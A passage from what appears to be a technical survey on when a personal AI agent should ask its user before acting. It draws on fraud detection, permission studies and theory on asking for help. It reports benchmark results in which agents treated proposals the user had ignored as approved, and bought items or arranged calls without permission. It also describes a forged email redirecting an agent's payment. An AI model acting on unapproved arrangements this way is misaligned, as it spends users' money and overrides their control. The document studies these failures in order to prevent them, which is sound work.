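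### Comparison with similar users

All of these scores would flag the €140 order in the week before Christmas, when many people buy more. *Peer group analysis* compares the user with people who used to behave like them. In *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, Weston, Hand and colleagues (2017) select a group of similar accounts for each account and flag the account if its later behaviour departs strongly from theirs. If the user's peers spend an average of €130 that week with a standard deviation of €12, the €140 order scores (140 − 130) / 12 = 0.83 instead of 4.0.

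Evidence on whether groups make better baselines than individuals is mixed. Wickramanayake and colleagues cite a fraud study in which looking for outliers relative to a cluster of similar cardholders worked better than looking for them relative to all cardholders or to the single card. But when Anderson and colleagues profiled computer programs to detect one posing as another, profiles of groups of programs were generally less sensitive than profiles of single ones. A likely reason is that a program produces thousands of records with a stable pattern, while a cardholder may produce a few dozen that change with the season.

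Comparing the user with peers helps an agent explain an unusual amount more than it helps the agent judge whether the user agrees to it. If other households are also ordering more this week, theft or error is less likely, but this user may still not want the larger order.

### Models that predict the next payment

Payment companies now also train large models on payment histories, rather than relying only on hand-picked totals and counts. Visa's TREASURE takes in a card's payments in order and predicts the next one, including a full probability distribution for the amount. Visa's network has more than 150 million merchants, so during training the model compares the true merchant with a sample of others rather than with all of them. Rare and new merchants share common labels, so a merchant absent from the training data still gets a probability. Yeh and colleagues report that TREASURE improved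 the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over Visa's production systems. Part of this improvement may come from approval and decline codes, which the model also learns to predict but an agent would not have.

Larger models do not improve every prediction. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, discusses PRAGMA, a model pre-trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. The improvement in predicting whether a subscription payment would repeat the following month was modest, and it hardly changed as the model grew a hundredfold. A household assistant could probably recognise the monthly electricity bill with a simple rule.

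*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from live payments. It describes a model with about 7 billion parameters that Ant International runs on its payment platform. The model combines separate histories of the user, the card and the device with details of the current payment and the user's links to other users. Between June and October 2026, Ant randomly assigned payments to this model or to one of two older ones. For the first eight weeks, the models only scored payments. The 0.5% of payments that the new model ranked as riskiest contained 29.8% of the bad ones, compared with 7.4% and 16.5% for the older models. Ant then let each model intervene in up to 0.5% of payments. The rate of chargebacks, payments that the bank reverses after a dispute, was 28% lower with the new model than with the weaker of the older ones.

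The three histories matter because they can disagree. Han and colleagues note that a user's own history may look ordinary while the device or network location carries a high risk. The system is also fast enough for an agent to run a similar check before every action. Fetching the histories takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the whole decision must take less than 250. But at this limit on interventions, the model missed about 70% of the bad payments.

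### Users with too little history

A user who has just installed the assistant has no past orders. This *cold start* is common in payment data. Lucas, Portier and colleagues needed a short sequence of earlier payments to calculate their scores, and 20% to 40% of payments had too few before them.

The usual remedy is to begin with the average for all users and move towards the user's own average as records accumulate:

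blended average = (*n* × user's average + *k* × population average) / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of the user's orders, and the prior weight *k* is the number of orders that the population average counts for. If a user has made three orders averaging €40, the population average is €85 and *k* is 10, the blended average is (3 × 40 + 10 × 85) / 13 = €74.6. After 30 orders averaging €40, it would be €51.3.

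The right weight depends on how much users differ. In the standard statistical model, *k* is the variance of one user's orders divided by the variance of different users' averages. If a typical user's orders vary by €15, a weight of 10 is correct only if users' averages differ by about €5. Households differ much more than that. If their averages vary by €30, the weight should be 0.25, and the blended average after three orders is €43.5. With a weight of 10, the assistant would treat an €80 order from this user as normal, although it is twice as much as they have ever spent on one order.

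Rates can be blended in the same way. If all 200 of a user's payments went to familiar payees, the estimated chance of paying a new one is 0%, which would make the first new payee infinitely surprising. If 5% of payments in the population go to new payees and this rate is given the weight of 20 payments, the estimate becomes 1 / 220, or 0.45%, and the surprise is 5.4 nats.

The population average should also come from people at the same stage of use. Bolton and Hand observe in *Statistical Fraud Detection* (2002) that people with their first credit card tend to use it cautiously, while those who move a debt from another card do not. New users of an agent may likewise try small tasks before trusting it with large ones, so their first months could look abnormal against the average for established users.

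A cold start can recur years later. An assistant with two years of grocery orders still has no history of insurance tasks when the user first asks it to renew a policy.

### Habits that change

A profile also becomes outdated as the user changes, which is one form of *drift*. Bolton and Hand note that legitimate customers may change gradually, and that a fraud detector has to adapt to these changes to avoid needless alarms. Some changes repeat on a calendar. Lucas and Jurgovsky describe a test that used a classifier to tell which of two days a card payment came from. Working days resembled one another, as did Fridays and Saturdays, and Sundays resembled public holidays. Comparing a user's Saturday shopping with their Tuesday shopping will therefore show departures that are only part of the normal weekly pattern.

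The speed of forgetting is usually set as a *half-life*, the time after which a record counts half as much as a new one. Javitz and Valdes recommend 30 days for the long-term profile in NIDES. Suppose a baby arrives and the user's weekly orders rise permanently from €80 to €120. With the standard deviation held at €15, the first €120 order scores 2.7. With a half-life of four weekly orders, the average reaches €100 after four orders at the new level, and the score halves to 1.3. With a half-life of half a year, the average is still €84 after those four orders and the score is 2.4, so the assistant might keep questioning orders that have become routine.

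Forgetting quickly also causes problems. With a half-life of four orders, the average is based on the equivalent of only about six orders, so chance variation moves it a great deal. The profile also loses track of rare but regular events. With a 30-day half-life, last year's insurance premium has only about 0.02% of the weight of a new payment, so the renewal looks like a payment to someone the user has never paid before. With a 180-day half-life, last year's premium keeps about a quarter of its original weight.

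A single half-life therefore doesn't suit everything an assistant records. Order sizes could fade from the profile within weeks, while the list of people the user has paid stays for years. NIDES measures decay in minutes for bursts of activity but in number of records for most other features, so a quiet weekend doesn't erase the short-term profile. Similarly, an assistant should not lose its record of a user's usual grocery order because the user bought no groceries during a month's holiday.

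Stotsky (2025), in *Development of New Methods for Detection & Control of Credit Card Fraud Attacks*, gives payments less weight as they age and drops those outside a short moving window, so that the limit on a normal amount follows recent shopping. Stotsky developed the method on about 24.4 million payments simulated by IBM, so it is weak evidence of how quickly real people's spending changes. Fast adaptation also makes it easier for an attacker to shift the profile in small steps.

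### What an agent should record

An agent's actions can depart from a user's past in ways that don't involve money, and security software already tracks some of these. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes profiles for people and for automated services. For a person, departures include a new device, a new application, or activity at an hour when they are almost never active. For a service, they include a new destination for outgoing data, a new reader of a dataset, and an abnormal number of calls. A personal agent acts for a person but operates like a service, so its profile needs features from both lists.

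| What to record | Example of a departure |
|---|---|
| Tool and operation | The assistant has only read the calendar before, and is about to cancel an appointment |
| Recipient | An email to an address the user has never written to |
| Type of data | A medical report attached to an email to the accountant |
| Reversibility | Permanent deletion of files that the user has always archived |
| Amount or quantity | Twelve cartons of oat drink instead of two |
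| Time and frequency | Five payments within ten minutes at three in the morning |

Reversibility belongs in the profile as well as in the cost rule, because permanent deletion is unusual for some users and routine for others.

The medical report example shows why single features are not enough. The user may often email the accountant and often send medical reports to a doctor, so only the combination of recipient and type of data is new. But Javitz and Valdes calculate that three features with 100 categories each produce a million combinations, most of which a user will never use. They also consider NIDES's limited use of combinations one of its main weaknesses. An agent could track only a few pairs that matter, such as recipient and type of data.

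Adding features to the profile also makes departures more common. If an ordinary action has a 2% chance of being new on each of 20 independent features, an agent that stops whenever an action is new on at least one feature would interrupt the user for about 33% of ordinary actions.

The developer must also choose whether to compare the action the agent is about to take, the request that led to it, or the situation in which both occur. *TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in agents, traces these anomalies to two sources, the user's instructions and the responses of the tools the agent calls. Comparing requests can only catch anomalies from the first source. If the user says "pay the electricity bill", as they do every month, but a forged email has supplied a new account number, the request will look normal even though the payee has changed.

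Comparing actions has the opposite weakness. If a thief asks the agent to find every file containing a password, the request would stand out, but the agent may carry it out using only routine actions, such as opening documents. The situation includes the device, the location and the material that the agent has just read. A new phone in a new country may be the only sign of a thief who asks for ordinary things.

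If an agent can compare only one of the three, the action is the best choice, because it causes the loss whatever prompted it. Recording the request too helps locate the problem. An ordinary request followed by an unusual action suggests that the agent misread the instruction or followed text that somebody else wrote. When both are unusual in the same way, as with the payment to the roofer, the agent probably did what the instruction said, but it is unclear who gave the instruction and whether they meant it.

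### Why the fraud analogy is limited

Most of the card fraud results depend on labels that record which past payments were fraudulent. Lucas and Jurgovsky explain that investigators assign these labels after consulting the cardholder, on average about a week after the payment. A classifier trained on labels learns which departures are associated with fraud, whereas a profile alone shows only that something is unusual. Bolton and Hand stress that such an analysis can seldom prove fraud and treat its result as a reason to investigate.

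The difference can be written as a formula. Observing a feature *x* changes the odds that an action is unwanted:

new odds = old odds × *P*(*x* | unwanted) / *P*(*x* | wanted)

A profile of normal behaviour estimates only the bottom of the fraction, which for a new payee is the 2% from the earlier example. If 80% of a thief's payments go to new payees, a new payee multiplies the odds of theft by 40. But if the agent's mistakes are mostly wrong quantities from the usual shop, perhaps only 2% of them involve a new payee, and a new payee is then no evidence of a mistake.

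An event that is rare for a user can still be evidence that the user produced it. In an example from Javitz and Valdes, one kind of event makes up 0.01% of a user's activity and 0.0001% of everyone else's. The event would look suspicious on a deviation score, even though it is 100 times as common in this user's activity as in other people's.

Lucas, Portier and colleagues estimate both parts of the fraction. They trained eight hidden Markov models, which treat a sequence as generated by unobserved states, on payments by all Belgian credit cards over three months in 2015. Four were trained on histories without fraud and four on histories with it. Each model gives the log-probability of the current payment and the two before it, and a classifier uses all eight numbers. They reason that a risky payment should be both far from normal behaviour and close to known fraud, so using both measures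 should reduce false alarms.

Agents rarely have the labelled data to train a classifier, because no one reviews an assistant's past actions for ones the user would have rejected, the way a bank's investigators review payments. Javitz and Valdes also lacked labelled examples of computer intrusions, and say they would probably have included a classifier if they had had them. The Ant model offers some hope that a small number of labels would be enough. For a Hong Kong payment service with only 732 bad payments in its training data, the model found 27.8% of bad payments when it was pre-trained on unlabelled histories and given a tenth of the labels, compared with 10.4% when it had all the labels but no pre-training. However, pre-training required payment histories on a scale that few agent developers have.

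An assistant could collect labels from the actions that users undo, decline or complain about, but these would probably be less complete than fraud labels. A cardholder has a strong reason to report a fraudulent payment, because the bank may refund it, whereas a user may never notice that the assistant chose a more expensive delivery slot. Users can also decline only the actions that the assistant asks about, so declined requests help little in identifying actions it should have asked about but didn't.

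The labels would also have to differ from fraud labels, which record whether somebody other than the rightful cardholder made the payment. If the user asks for €240 and the assistant sends €2,400, a fraud model could correctly classify the payment as genuine, because the instruction came from the rightful user. A profile may catch this error because the amount is unusual, but it will miss any mistake that repeats. Javitz and Valdes give the example of an employee who exploits a flaw in the operating system so routinely that NIDES would treat it as normal behaviour. Similarly, if an assistant has bought the wrong coffee filters every month for a year, the records will show them as the usual purchase.

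## What past behaviour and past approvals say about permission

The user never chose the wrong coffee filters that fill the assistant's records. Whether a record is evidence of permission depends on how each entry got there. Three kinds of entry are easy to confuse:

- *Behaviour* is what the user did without the agent, such as ordering a takeaway every Friday.
- *Approvals* are actions that the user agreed to when the agent asked, such as paying a €60 electricity bill.
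- *Ignored proposals* are suggestions from the agent that the user never answered. For example, the assistant offers to reorder washing powder whenever it runs low, and the user changes the subject.

Past behaviour shows that the user wanted something at the time, but not that they would let an agent do it for them. An approval shows that they let the agent do it at least once, while an ignored proposal shows neither. If the user's profile contains only the note "buys washing powder", the agent can't tell whether the note came from the user's own behaviour, an approval or an ignored proposal.

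### Behaviour and answers on smartphones

Researchers studied a similar problem on smartphones. From version 6, Android asked the user the first time an app requested a type of data, then applied the answer to all of that app's later requests for it. A user who shared their location for a map feature therefore also let the app use it for advertising. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) proposed asking only when a request was likely to defy the user's expectations, which is an early form of deviation trigger.

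Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, tested this idea with 131 people, who used phones with a modified version of Android for about a month. Apps requested sensitive data roughly every six seconds, far too often to ask the user each time. Instead, participants saw a prompt once a day about a recent request and said whether they would have allowed it. They wanted to block 60% of these requests. Their answers had no effect on the phone, so participants may have answered differently from people who would lose a feature by refusing.

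The study compared how well a user's behaviour, including browsing and calling habits and how they locked the phone, and their past answers predicted what they would allow. About half of the participants (53%) allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything. For them, a model trained on other people's data and given only the user's behaviour predicted answers with a median accuracy of 93%. The other 47% gave answers that depended on the situation, such as whether the app was visible on the screen. The model's accuracy for this group was 56%, only slightly better than chance. In a separate test, the models also had details of each request, and accuracy for the situational group was 69.5% with behaviour added and 75.5% with past answers added.

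The full system learned from other users and from up to 12 answers by the new user. Its median accuracy was 96.8%, compared with about 84% for Android's rule, which needed a similar number of questions. The system was much less accurate for situational users, although it cut the error rate for this group by 43%, from about 36% to 20%.

Ten participants remained hard to predict after 12 answers, with a median accuracy of 60%. Wijesekera and colleagues suggested that the phone should ask such people fewer questions and accept more errors, since further answers might not help. That may be reasonable when an app requests the names of nearby wifi networks, as in over half of the study's questions, but not when an agent is about to make a payment.

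### Predicting what an agent may share

An agent may need types of data that no developer has listed in advance, so a model trained on a fixed set of permissions is not enough. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people online to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about tasks such as booking a trip or retrieving tax documents. For each piece of data the assistant might share with a tool, they could choose "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

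The researchers then built a model that combines two methods to predict these answers. The first gives a language model the user's earlier answers, age group, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy. The second, *collaborative filtering*, finds people whose answers resemble the user's and uses their other answers to predict the ones the user hasn't given. The language model receives only the most confident of these predictions, covering about 35% of requests, because including all of them made the results worse.

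Wu and colleagues tested the combined model on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, and it predicted 85.1% of them correctly. The language model alone predicted 84.4% correctly, so the answers of similar users added less than a percentage point. When the combined model decided only the cases in which it was most confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but its *coverage*, the share of decisions that a system makes without asking the user, fell to 25.9%. An error rate of 5.6% is still high. If an interruption costs €0.50, the cost rule would allow an agent to act at that error rate only when a mistake costs less than about €9.

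Accuracy depended heavily on the user's own history:

| Past queries answered by the user | Accuracy | Data the user wanted to withhold that the model would have shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

The accuracy with no history was slightly lower than a rule that shared everything would have achieved, because "always share" made up 69.3% of the scored answers. But that rule would have shared everything that users wanted to withhold.

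The model was least reliable for sensitive data and inconsistent users. It was right 59.1% of the time about payment details, compared with 100% for fitness goals. With payment details, it mostly erred by withholding them from tools the user would have shared them with, which would lead to needless questions rather than leaks. Accuracy was 49.0% for one participant, who shared freely in areas such as travel and health but mostly refused in finance and shopping. The model tended to apply this participant's pattern in one group of areas to the other.

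Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, used the same data for a harder test. They predicted the answers of 51 people from background information alone and counted every answer except "always share" as a lack of permission. Their model had a ROC-AUC of 0.68, where random guessing would score 0.5. This figure isn't comparable with the 85.1%, which relies on each user's own answers, but it suggests that a new user's background is a weak substitute for the history an agent doesn't yet have.

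### Approving an action and delegating the next one

The 85.1% covers only "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%. For the rest, more than half, they chose "ask me next time", and Wu and colleagues left these requests out of the test. So the results don't show whether the model can recognise the requests that a user wants to decide personally, which is the main thing a trigger for deference has to do.

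The omitted answers are the study's best evidence of how much permission a user gives by saying yes. When the agent needed a piece of data and participants also thought it necessary, they agreed to share it 88.9% of the time. But 47.1% of the answers were "yes, but ask me next time", so more than half of the approvals applied only to that occasion. In an agent's log that records only yes or no, a user who agreed ten times on condition of being asked again looks the same as one who agreed to everything in advance.

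Some approvals are also mistakes. When the agent wrongly presented data as necessary and participants believed it, they shared the data in 78.2% of cases. An assistant that learned from those approvals would keep requesting data it doesn't need, and would have the user's agreement on record.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides evidence on how well a user's answer about one action carries over to similar actions. Before supervising an agent through a simulated day, participants without a software background judged two examples in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The 35 participants who then set a standing rule for each category gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases. In three of the categories, one example was part of a task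 the user had requested and the other was not. Many people would let an agent pay a small fee that a task requires but not buy an optional extra, although both are spending.

When these participants had to choose a single rule for the whole category, they chose "ask" 114 times out of 140. During the simulated day, the agent asked them to approve 56 unrequested actions of kinds they had earlier said it should never take. They approved 24, so an earlier refusal was a poor guide to the later answer. Yan notes that the study can't show why. Seeing the details may have changed their minds, or they may have approved without much thought because nothing real was at stake.

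Even a consistent user needs to approve many actions before their history alone justifies going ahead without asking. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple estimate that assumes no other knowledge of the user, puts the chance of a refusal after *n* approvals in a row at

1 / (*n* + 2)

After 50 approved grocery orders, the estimated chance of a mistake is 1 / 52, or 1.9%. The threshold for a €90 loss is 0.56%, so the assistant should still ask. It would need 178 approvals, or more than three years of weekly orders, before it could stop asking. A €9 loss would require only 16 approvals, and a €2,400 loss about 4,800. Knowledge of similar users could reduce these numbers, but approvals alone can replace a question only when mistakes are cheap or the action is very frequent.

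An approval can also cover less than it seems to. Cui and colleagues arrange permissions in a hierarchy in which, for example, placing an order requires permission both to fill the basket and to use the card. Permission to place the order therefore includes the other two permissions, but permission to fill the basket doesn't extend to the order. Their model estimates the chance that a user allows the order by multiplying probabilities. If a user has a 90% chance of letting the agent fill the basket, a 60% chance of letting it use the card and, having allowed both, a 70% chance of allowing the order, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38%, and a long record of filled baskets raises only the first of these numbers.

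### Proposals that the user ignored

An agent that remembers conversations can also mistake its own suggestions for the user's instructions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, call the ability to tell them apart *Grounding Awareness*. In one of their examples, an assistant offers to accept invitations from now on whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version, the user makes this the default. In another, without answering, they ask how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The assistant should accept in the first case and ask the user in the second.

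The benchmark contains 160 such scenarios, each with five versions, for a total of 800 test cases. In four versions, the agent makes the proposal and the user accepts it, ignores it, accepts it only for certain situations, or later changes it. In the fifth, the agent never makes the proposal. The test cases are set in simulated histories of 18 conversations over two to five months. The later request is the same in all five versions, so only the earlier exchange can justify a different action.

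The main test pairs an accepted proposal with an ignored one, and the agent passes only if it acts in the first case and asks in the second. An agent that always acts or always asks scores zero, and one that chooses at random would pass 25% of pairs. Chen and colleagues tested four language models, each without memory, with the full history, and with each of four memory systems. The best combination of model and memory setup passed 23% of pairs.

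Some of the failures began when the agent saved the conversation. In one scenario, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user replied by asking when their passport would expire. A memory system called LangMem stored the suggestion as the user's preference. All four models later bought such an audiobook without asking, and one model's explanation cited that preference. In tests, when two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, saved proposals that the user had ignored, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user.

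A deviation trigger would miss such a purchase too, because it matches the profile.

More complete memory can make the problem worse. Qwen, using the Mem0 memory system, wrongly carried out 26% of the proposals that users had ignored. When the researchers added the text of the agent's proposals to its memory, the rate rose to 53%. Adding a note on whether the user had accepted each proposal lowered it to 29%. Even with the full original conversation, no model passed more than 14% of pairs.

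The proposed fix, the *Grounding Layer*, works alongside the existing model and memory system and has three parts:

1. A ledger lists each arrangement with who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, which situations it covers, and the part of the conversation that supports this. A proposal stays pending until the user accepts it.
2. Before any action with consequences, a check compares the action with the ledger. The action can go ahead under an accepted arrangement that covers it, but the agent must ask if the proposal is pending or rejected. Actions unrelated to any entry can proceed.
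3. A second check searches the original conversation for proposals or changes that the ledger missed.

The layer increased the share of pairs that the agent got right in all ten combinations tested:

| Memory | DeepSeek, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 6% → 56% | 13% → 49% |
| Mem0 | 7% → 37% | 13% → 49% |
| A-Mem | 13% → 43% | 9% → 53% |
| MemOS | 21% → 44% | 13% → 41% |
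| LangMem | 17% → 36% | 21% → 51% |

With LangMem, the rate of carrying out proposals without permission fell from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for Qwen. But even the best combination failed 44% of pairs. The ledger itself may matter less than the checks. With the MemOS memory system, a version that kept no ledger but consulted the original conversation and applied the same rules passed 27% of pairs with DeepSeek and 36% with Qwen. Adding the ledger clearly improved the result for DeepSeek, but the five-point gain for Qwen could be due to chance.

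People also seldom accept or ignore a proposal as clearly as they do in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues examined 395 proposals by assistants in a collection of real chatbot conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7% and did not respond to 24%. Most often (41%), they carried on in a way that implied acceptance. If an assistant offers to register the user for in-person sessions from now on, and the user replies "Email me the schedule and the address", they have probably accepted in-person registration this time but not a standing arrangement. It is safest to record the approval as covering one occasion, although the assistant will then have to ask again next time.

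Arrangements that a user has accepted need limits too. In one scenario, the user agreed to video calls "with Leah only". Given the full history, all four models arranged a video call with Leah, but three also set one up with the user's editor without asking.

### Habits and wishes

Even if every entry in the record were labelled correctly, it would show only what the user did, which may not be what they want now. A user may order a takeaway every Friday and regret it the next day. Someone who has stopped drinking may still have two years of wine in their grocery history. Others keep paying for a subscription because cancelling it is a nuisance. An assistant that treats these patterns as instructions would repeat choices the user no longer wants to make, and would take away their chance to choose differently.

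A deviation trigger can work against a user who is trying to change a habit. If the user usually orders a takeaway on Fridays, the agent orders it without asking because it matches their profile. The first time the user skips the takeaway or orders from a greengrocer, the agent may ask whether they are sure. The user would have to confirm each step of the new habit, while the old one would need no confirmation.

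Past consent has a similar limit. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes traditional consent as permission for an action that is used up once the action takes place. With agents, this process extends over many steps and services, and if the user withdraws consent halfway, another agent may still continue. Users also need a way to correct permissions they gave earlier. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 research papers and open-source systems, found that few let users edit or revoke permissions, although most of the five commercial agents it examined did.

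One reply to the objection is that an agent should learn what the user wants from instructions and answers, and use the profile only to notice when an instruction looks unusual and ask about it. A wrong profile does much less harm when used this way than when used to infer the user's wishes. If the assistant wrongly questions a grocery order the user requested, the user loses €0.50 worth of attention. If it places an order that nobody requested because the profile makes it look usual, the user may lose €90.

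This reply is incomplete, because an agent that decides when to ask also decides when not to. If a low deviation score is enough for an action to go ahead, the agent is in effect treating the profile as permission. The reply works only if the agent first checks that an instruction or an accepted arrangement covers the action. The profile can then give the agent a reason to ask, but it can't substitute for permission. The assistant must not order an unrequested takeaway on Friday, however many Fridays the user has ordered one. It may place a grocery order that the user requested, but it should stop and ask if the amount is far above normal.

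Applied strictly, this rule means that the user has to request every weekly order. To reduce this work, Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, the agent could propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. The user's habit would give the agent a reason to propose the rule, but the agent would have permission only if the user confirmed it. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should keep asking.

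The rule doesn't protect users who keep requesting things they regret. If someone asks for their usual Friday takeaway, the assistant has an instruction and a low deviation score, so it should place the order. A user who wants help stopping has to say so, perhaps by telling the assistant to check with them before ordering any takeaway. The assistant can't work this out from the order history, which looks the same whether the user enjoys the takeaways or regrets them.

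## Comparing and combining the two triggers

The usual Friday takeaway sets off neither trigger, because the instruction is clear and the order is familiar. In other tasks, one trigger can fire without the other. The table shows which triggers fire in each of the household assistant's four situations. It also shows what the assistant does if it asks when either trigger fires, and what it does if it asks only when both fire.

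| Situation | Self-uncertainty | Deviation | Ask if either fires | Ask only if both fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly grocery order, €90 | Silent | Silent | Acts | Acts |
| Oat drink out of stock | Fires | Silent | Asks | Acts |
| €2,400 to a new payee | Silent | Fires | Asks | Acts |
| €310 invoice from an unknown company | Fires | Fires | Asks | Asks |

The cost rule gives each policy an expected cost. Acting without asking has an expected cost of €0.18 for the grocery order, €0.40 for the oat drink, €2.40 for the payment and €62 for the invoice. Asking costs €0.50, and we assume for simplicity that it prevents the whole loss.

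| Policy | Questions | Expected cost of all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | €64.98 |
| Self-uncertainty alone | 2 | €3.58 |
| Only if both fire | 1 | €3.48 |
| Always ask | 4 | €2.00 |
| If either fires | 3 | €1.68 |
| Deviation alone | 2 | €1.58 |

Relying on deviation alone costs the least here, but only because a wrong carton of oat drink does little harm. If someone in the house had a nut allergy and a wrong carton cost the equivalent of €500, relying on deviation alone would cost €251.18, while asking when either trigger fires would still cost €1.68. Neither trigger measures how bad a mistake would be, so no fixed way of combining them is best for every task.

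### When the two triggers coincide

The triggers disagree about the €2,400 payment because the language model's certainty is about the instruction, not the user. Suppose the agent instead had a calibrated model of what this user approves of. That model should become less certain as an action gets further from the cases in its data, so its self-uncertainty would also work as a deviation score.

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model with this property. It treats each action as a point and gives every point an estimate and a variance, which measures how unsure the estimate is. A function called the *kernel* sets how much one action reveals about another. With the kernel exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance between two actions, an observation reveals nearly everything about an almost identical action and nearly nothing about a distant one. The variance is 1 everywhere at the start. After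 one noiseless observation it becomes

variance = 1 − [exp(−*d*²/2)]² = 1 − exp(−*d*²)

which is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

For example, suppose a positive value means that the user approves of an action, and the user has given a €60 electricity bill a value of 1. For a similar bill at a distance of 0.5, the model estimates a value of 0.88 and a 3% chance that the user objects. For a payment at a distance of 2, it estimates a value of 0.14 and a 45% chance, close to the 50% it would give with no data.

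The variance depends on the distance but not on the user's answer, so it would be the same if the user had refused to pay the bill. In this model, a threshold on variance therefore stops exactly the same actions as a threshold on distance. With more observations, the variance depends on both how close the nearest past case is and how many past cases are nearby.

The two triggers also differ when the user's choices are noisy. If the user picks each of two oat drinks about half the time, the model's prediction of the next choice stays uncertain however many past choices it has seen, even though the situation is familiar. Self-uncertainty and deviation coincide only in the part of the uncertainty that comes from missing data.

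Many models also remain confident when they should be uncertain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines image classifiers given inputs outside their training data. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs.

Measuring distance inside such a network can also fail. Li, Lu and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether distance in its learned features could identify dogs as new. The ROC-AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. In larger networks, keeping only the most useful features raised the ROC-AUC by more than 10 points on average, but the features that were best for detecting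 one kind of new image made other kinds harder to detect. The researchers argue that a hybrid of confidence and feature distance has the same problem, since neither measures whether an input comes from a different source.

A profile with plain entries such as payee and amount avoids part of this difficulty. An agent can look up whether the user has paid a roofer before, without relying on what a network happened to learn. The developer still has to guess which entries will matter.

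### Asking when no similar case has an answer

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove what an agent can achieve by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. In their model, an agent faces a long series of decisions, and at each one it can either act or ask a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up.

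The agent never observes the probabilities, and the mentor's answers are its only feedback. Its *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. As the number of decisions *T* grows, the agent should bring both its total regret and the share of decisions on which it asks the mentor towards zero.

To learn anything from an answer, the agent must be able to apply it elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: for any two situations *x* and *x*′,

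|*μ*(*x*, mentor's action in *x*) − *μ*(*x*, mentor's action in *x*′)| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′)

Here *μ* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *L* is a constant. If *L* is 0.1 and two situations are 0.05 apart, using the mentor's answer from one in the other changes that probability by at most half a percentage point.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how the agent describes a situation. Two invoices that differ by one digit in the account number are almost identical as text, but the money goes to different people. A suitable description would have to represent them as very different.

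The impossibility theorem shows that, even with local generalization, no agent whose share of questions falls towards zero can succeed in every environment. In the worst case, the expected regret of any such agent approaches 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof describes each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into short sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and learning which one doesn't help the agent in the other sections. Suppose there are a million decisions, 10,000 sections and *L* = 1. An agent that asks in only a few hundred sections has to guess in nearly all the rest, and it is wrong about half the time. A wrong action has an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of causing catastrophe, but the agent takes about half a million of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about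 4 in a million.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a known set that is simple enough to learn. Learning theory has standard measures of this simplicity, the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension, and one of them must be finite. With the VC dimension, the situations must also not be too concentrated on a few points. The algorithm then combines ordinary learning with a test of familiarity:

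1. The agent gives each candidate rule a weight according to how well it has matched the mentor's answers. It asks an occasional question at random to keep these weights accurate.
2. It chooses a rule, with heavily weighted ones more likely, and looks up the action that the rule proposes.
3. It finds the most similar situation in which it asked the mentor and the answer was that same action. If this situation is too far away, the agent asks and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the action.

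The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance test keeps each mistake small. The test is stricter than a check for familiar situations because it also requires that the user chose the same action in a similar past case. Suppose the user has answered twenty questions about old downloads, choosing to archive them each time, and the agent now proposes to delete a similar batch. The agent asks, even though the situation is familiar, because the user has not chosen deletion in any similar case.

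For *n* features, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)), and regret shrinks at least as fast as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), apart from constants and logarithms. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, later lowered the exponent for questions to (2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2), while the one for regret became −1/(2*n*+2). After a million decisions, the leading terms are:

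| | One feature | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, 2024 bound | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Questions, 2025 bound | 32,000 | 530,000 |
| Regret, 2024 bound | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Regret, 2025 bound | 0.03 | 0.53 |

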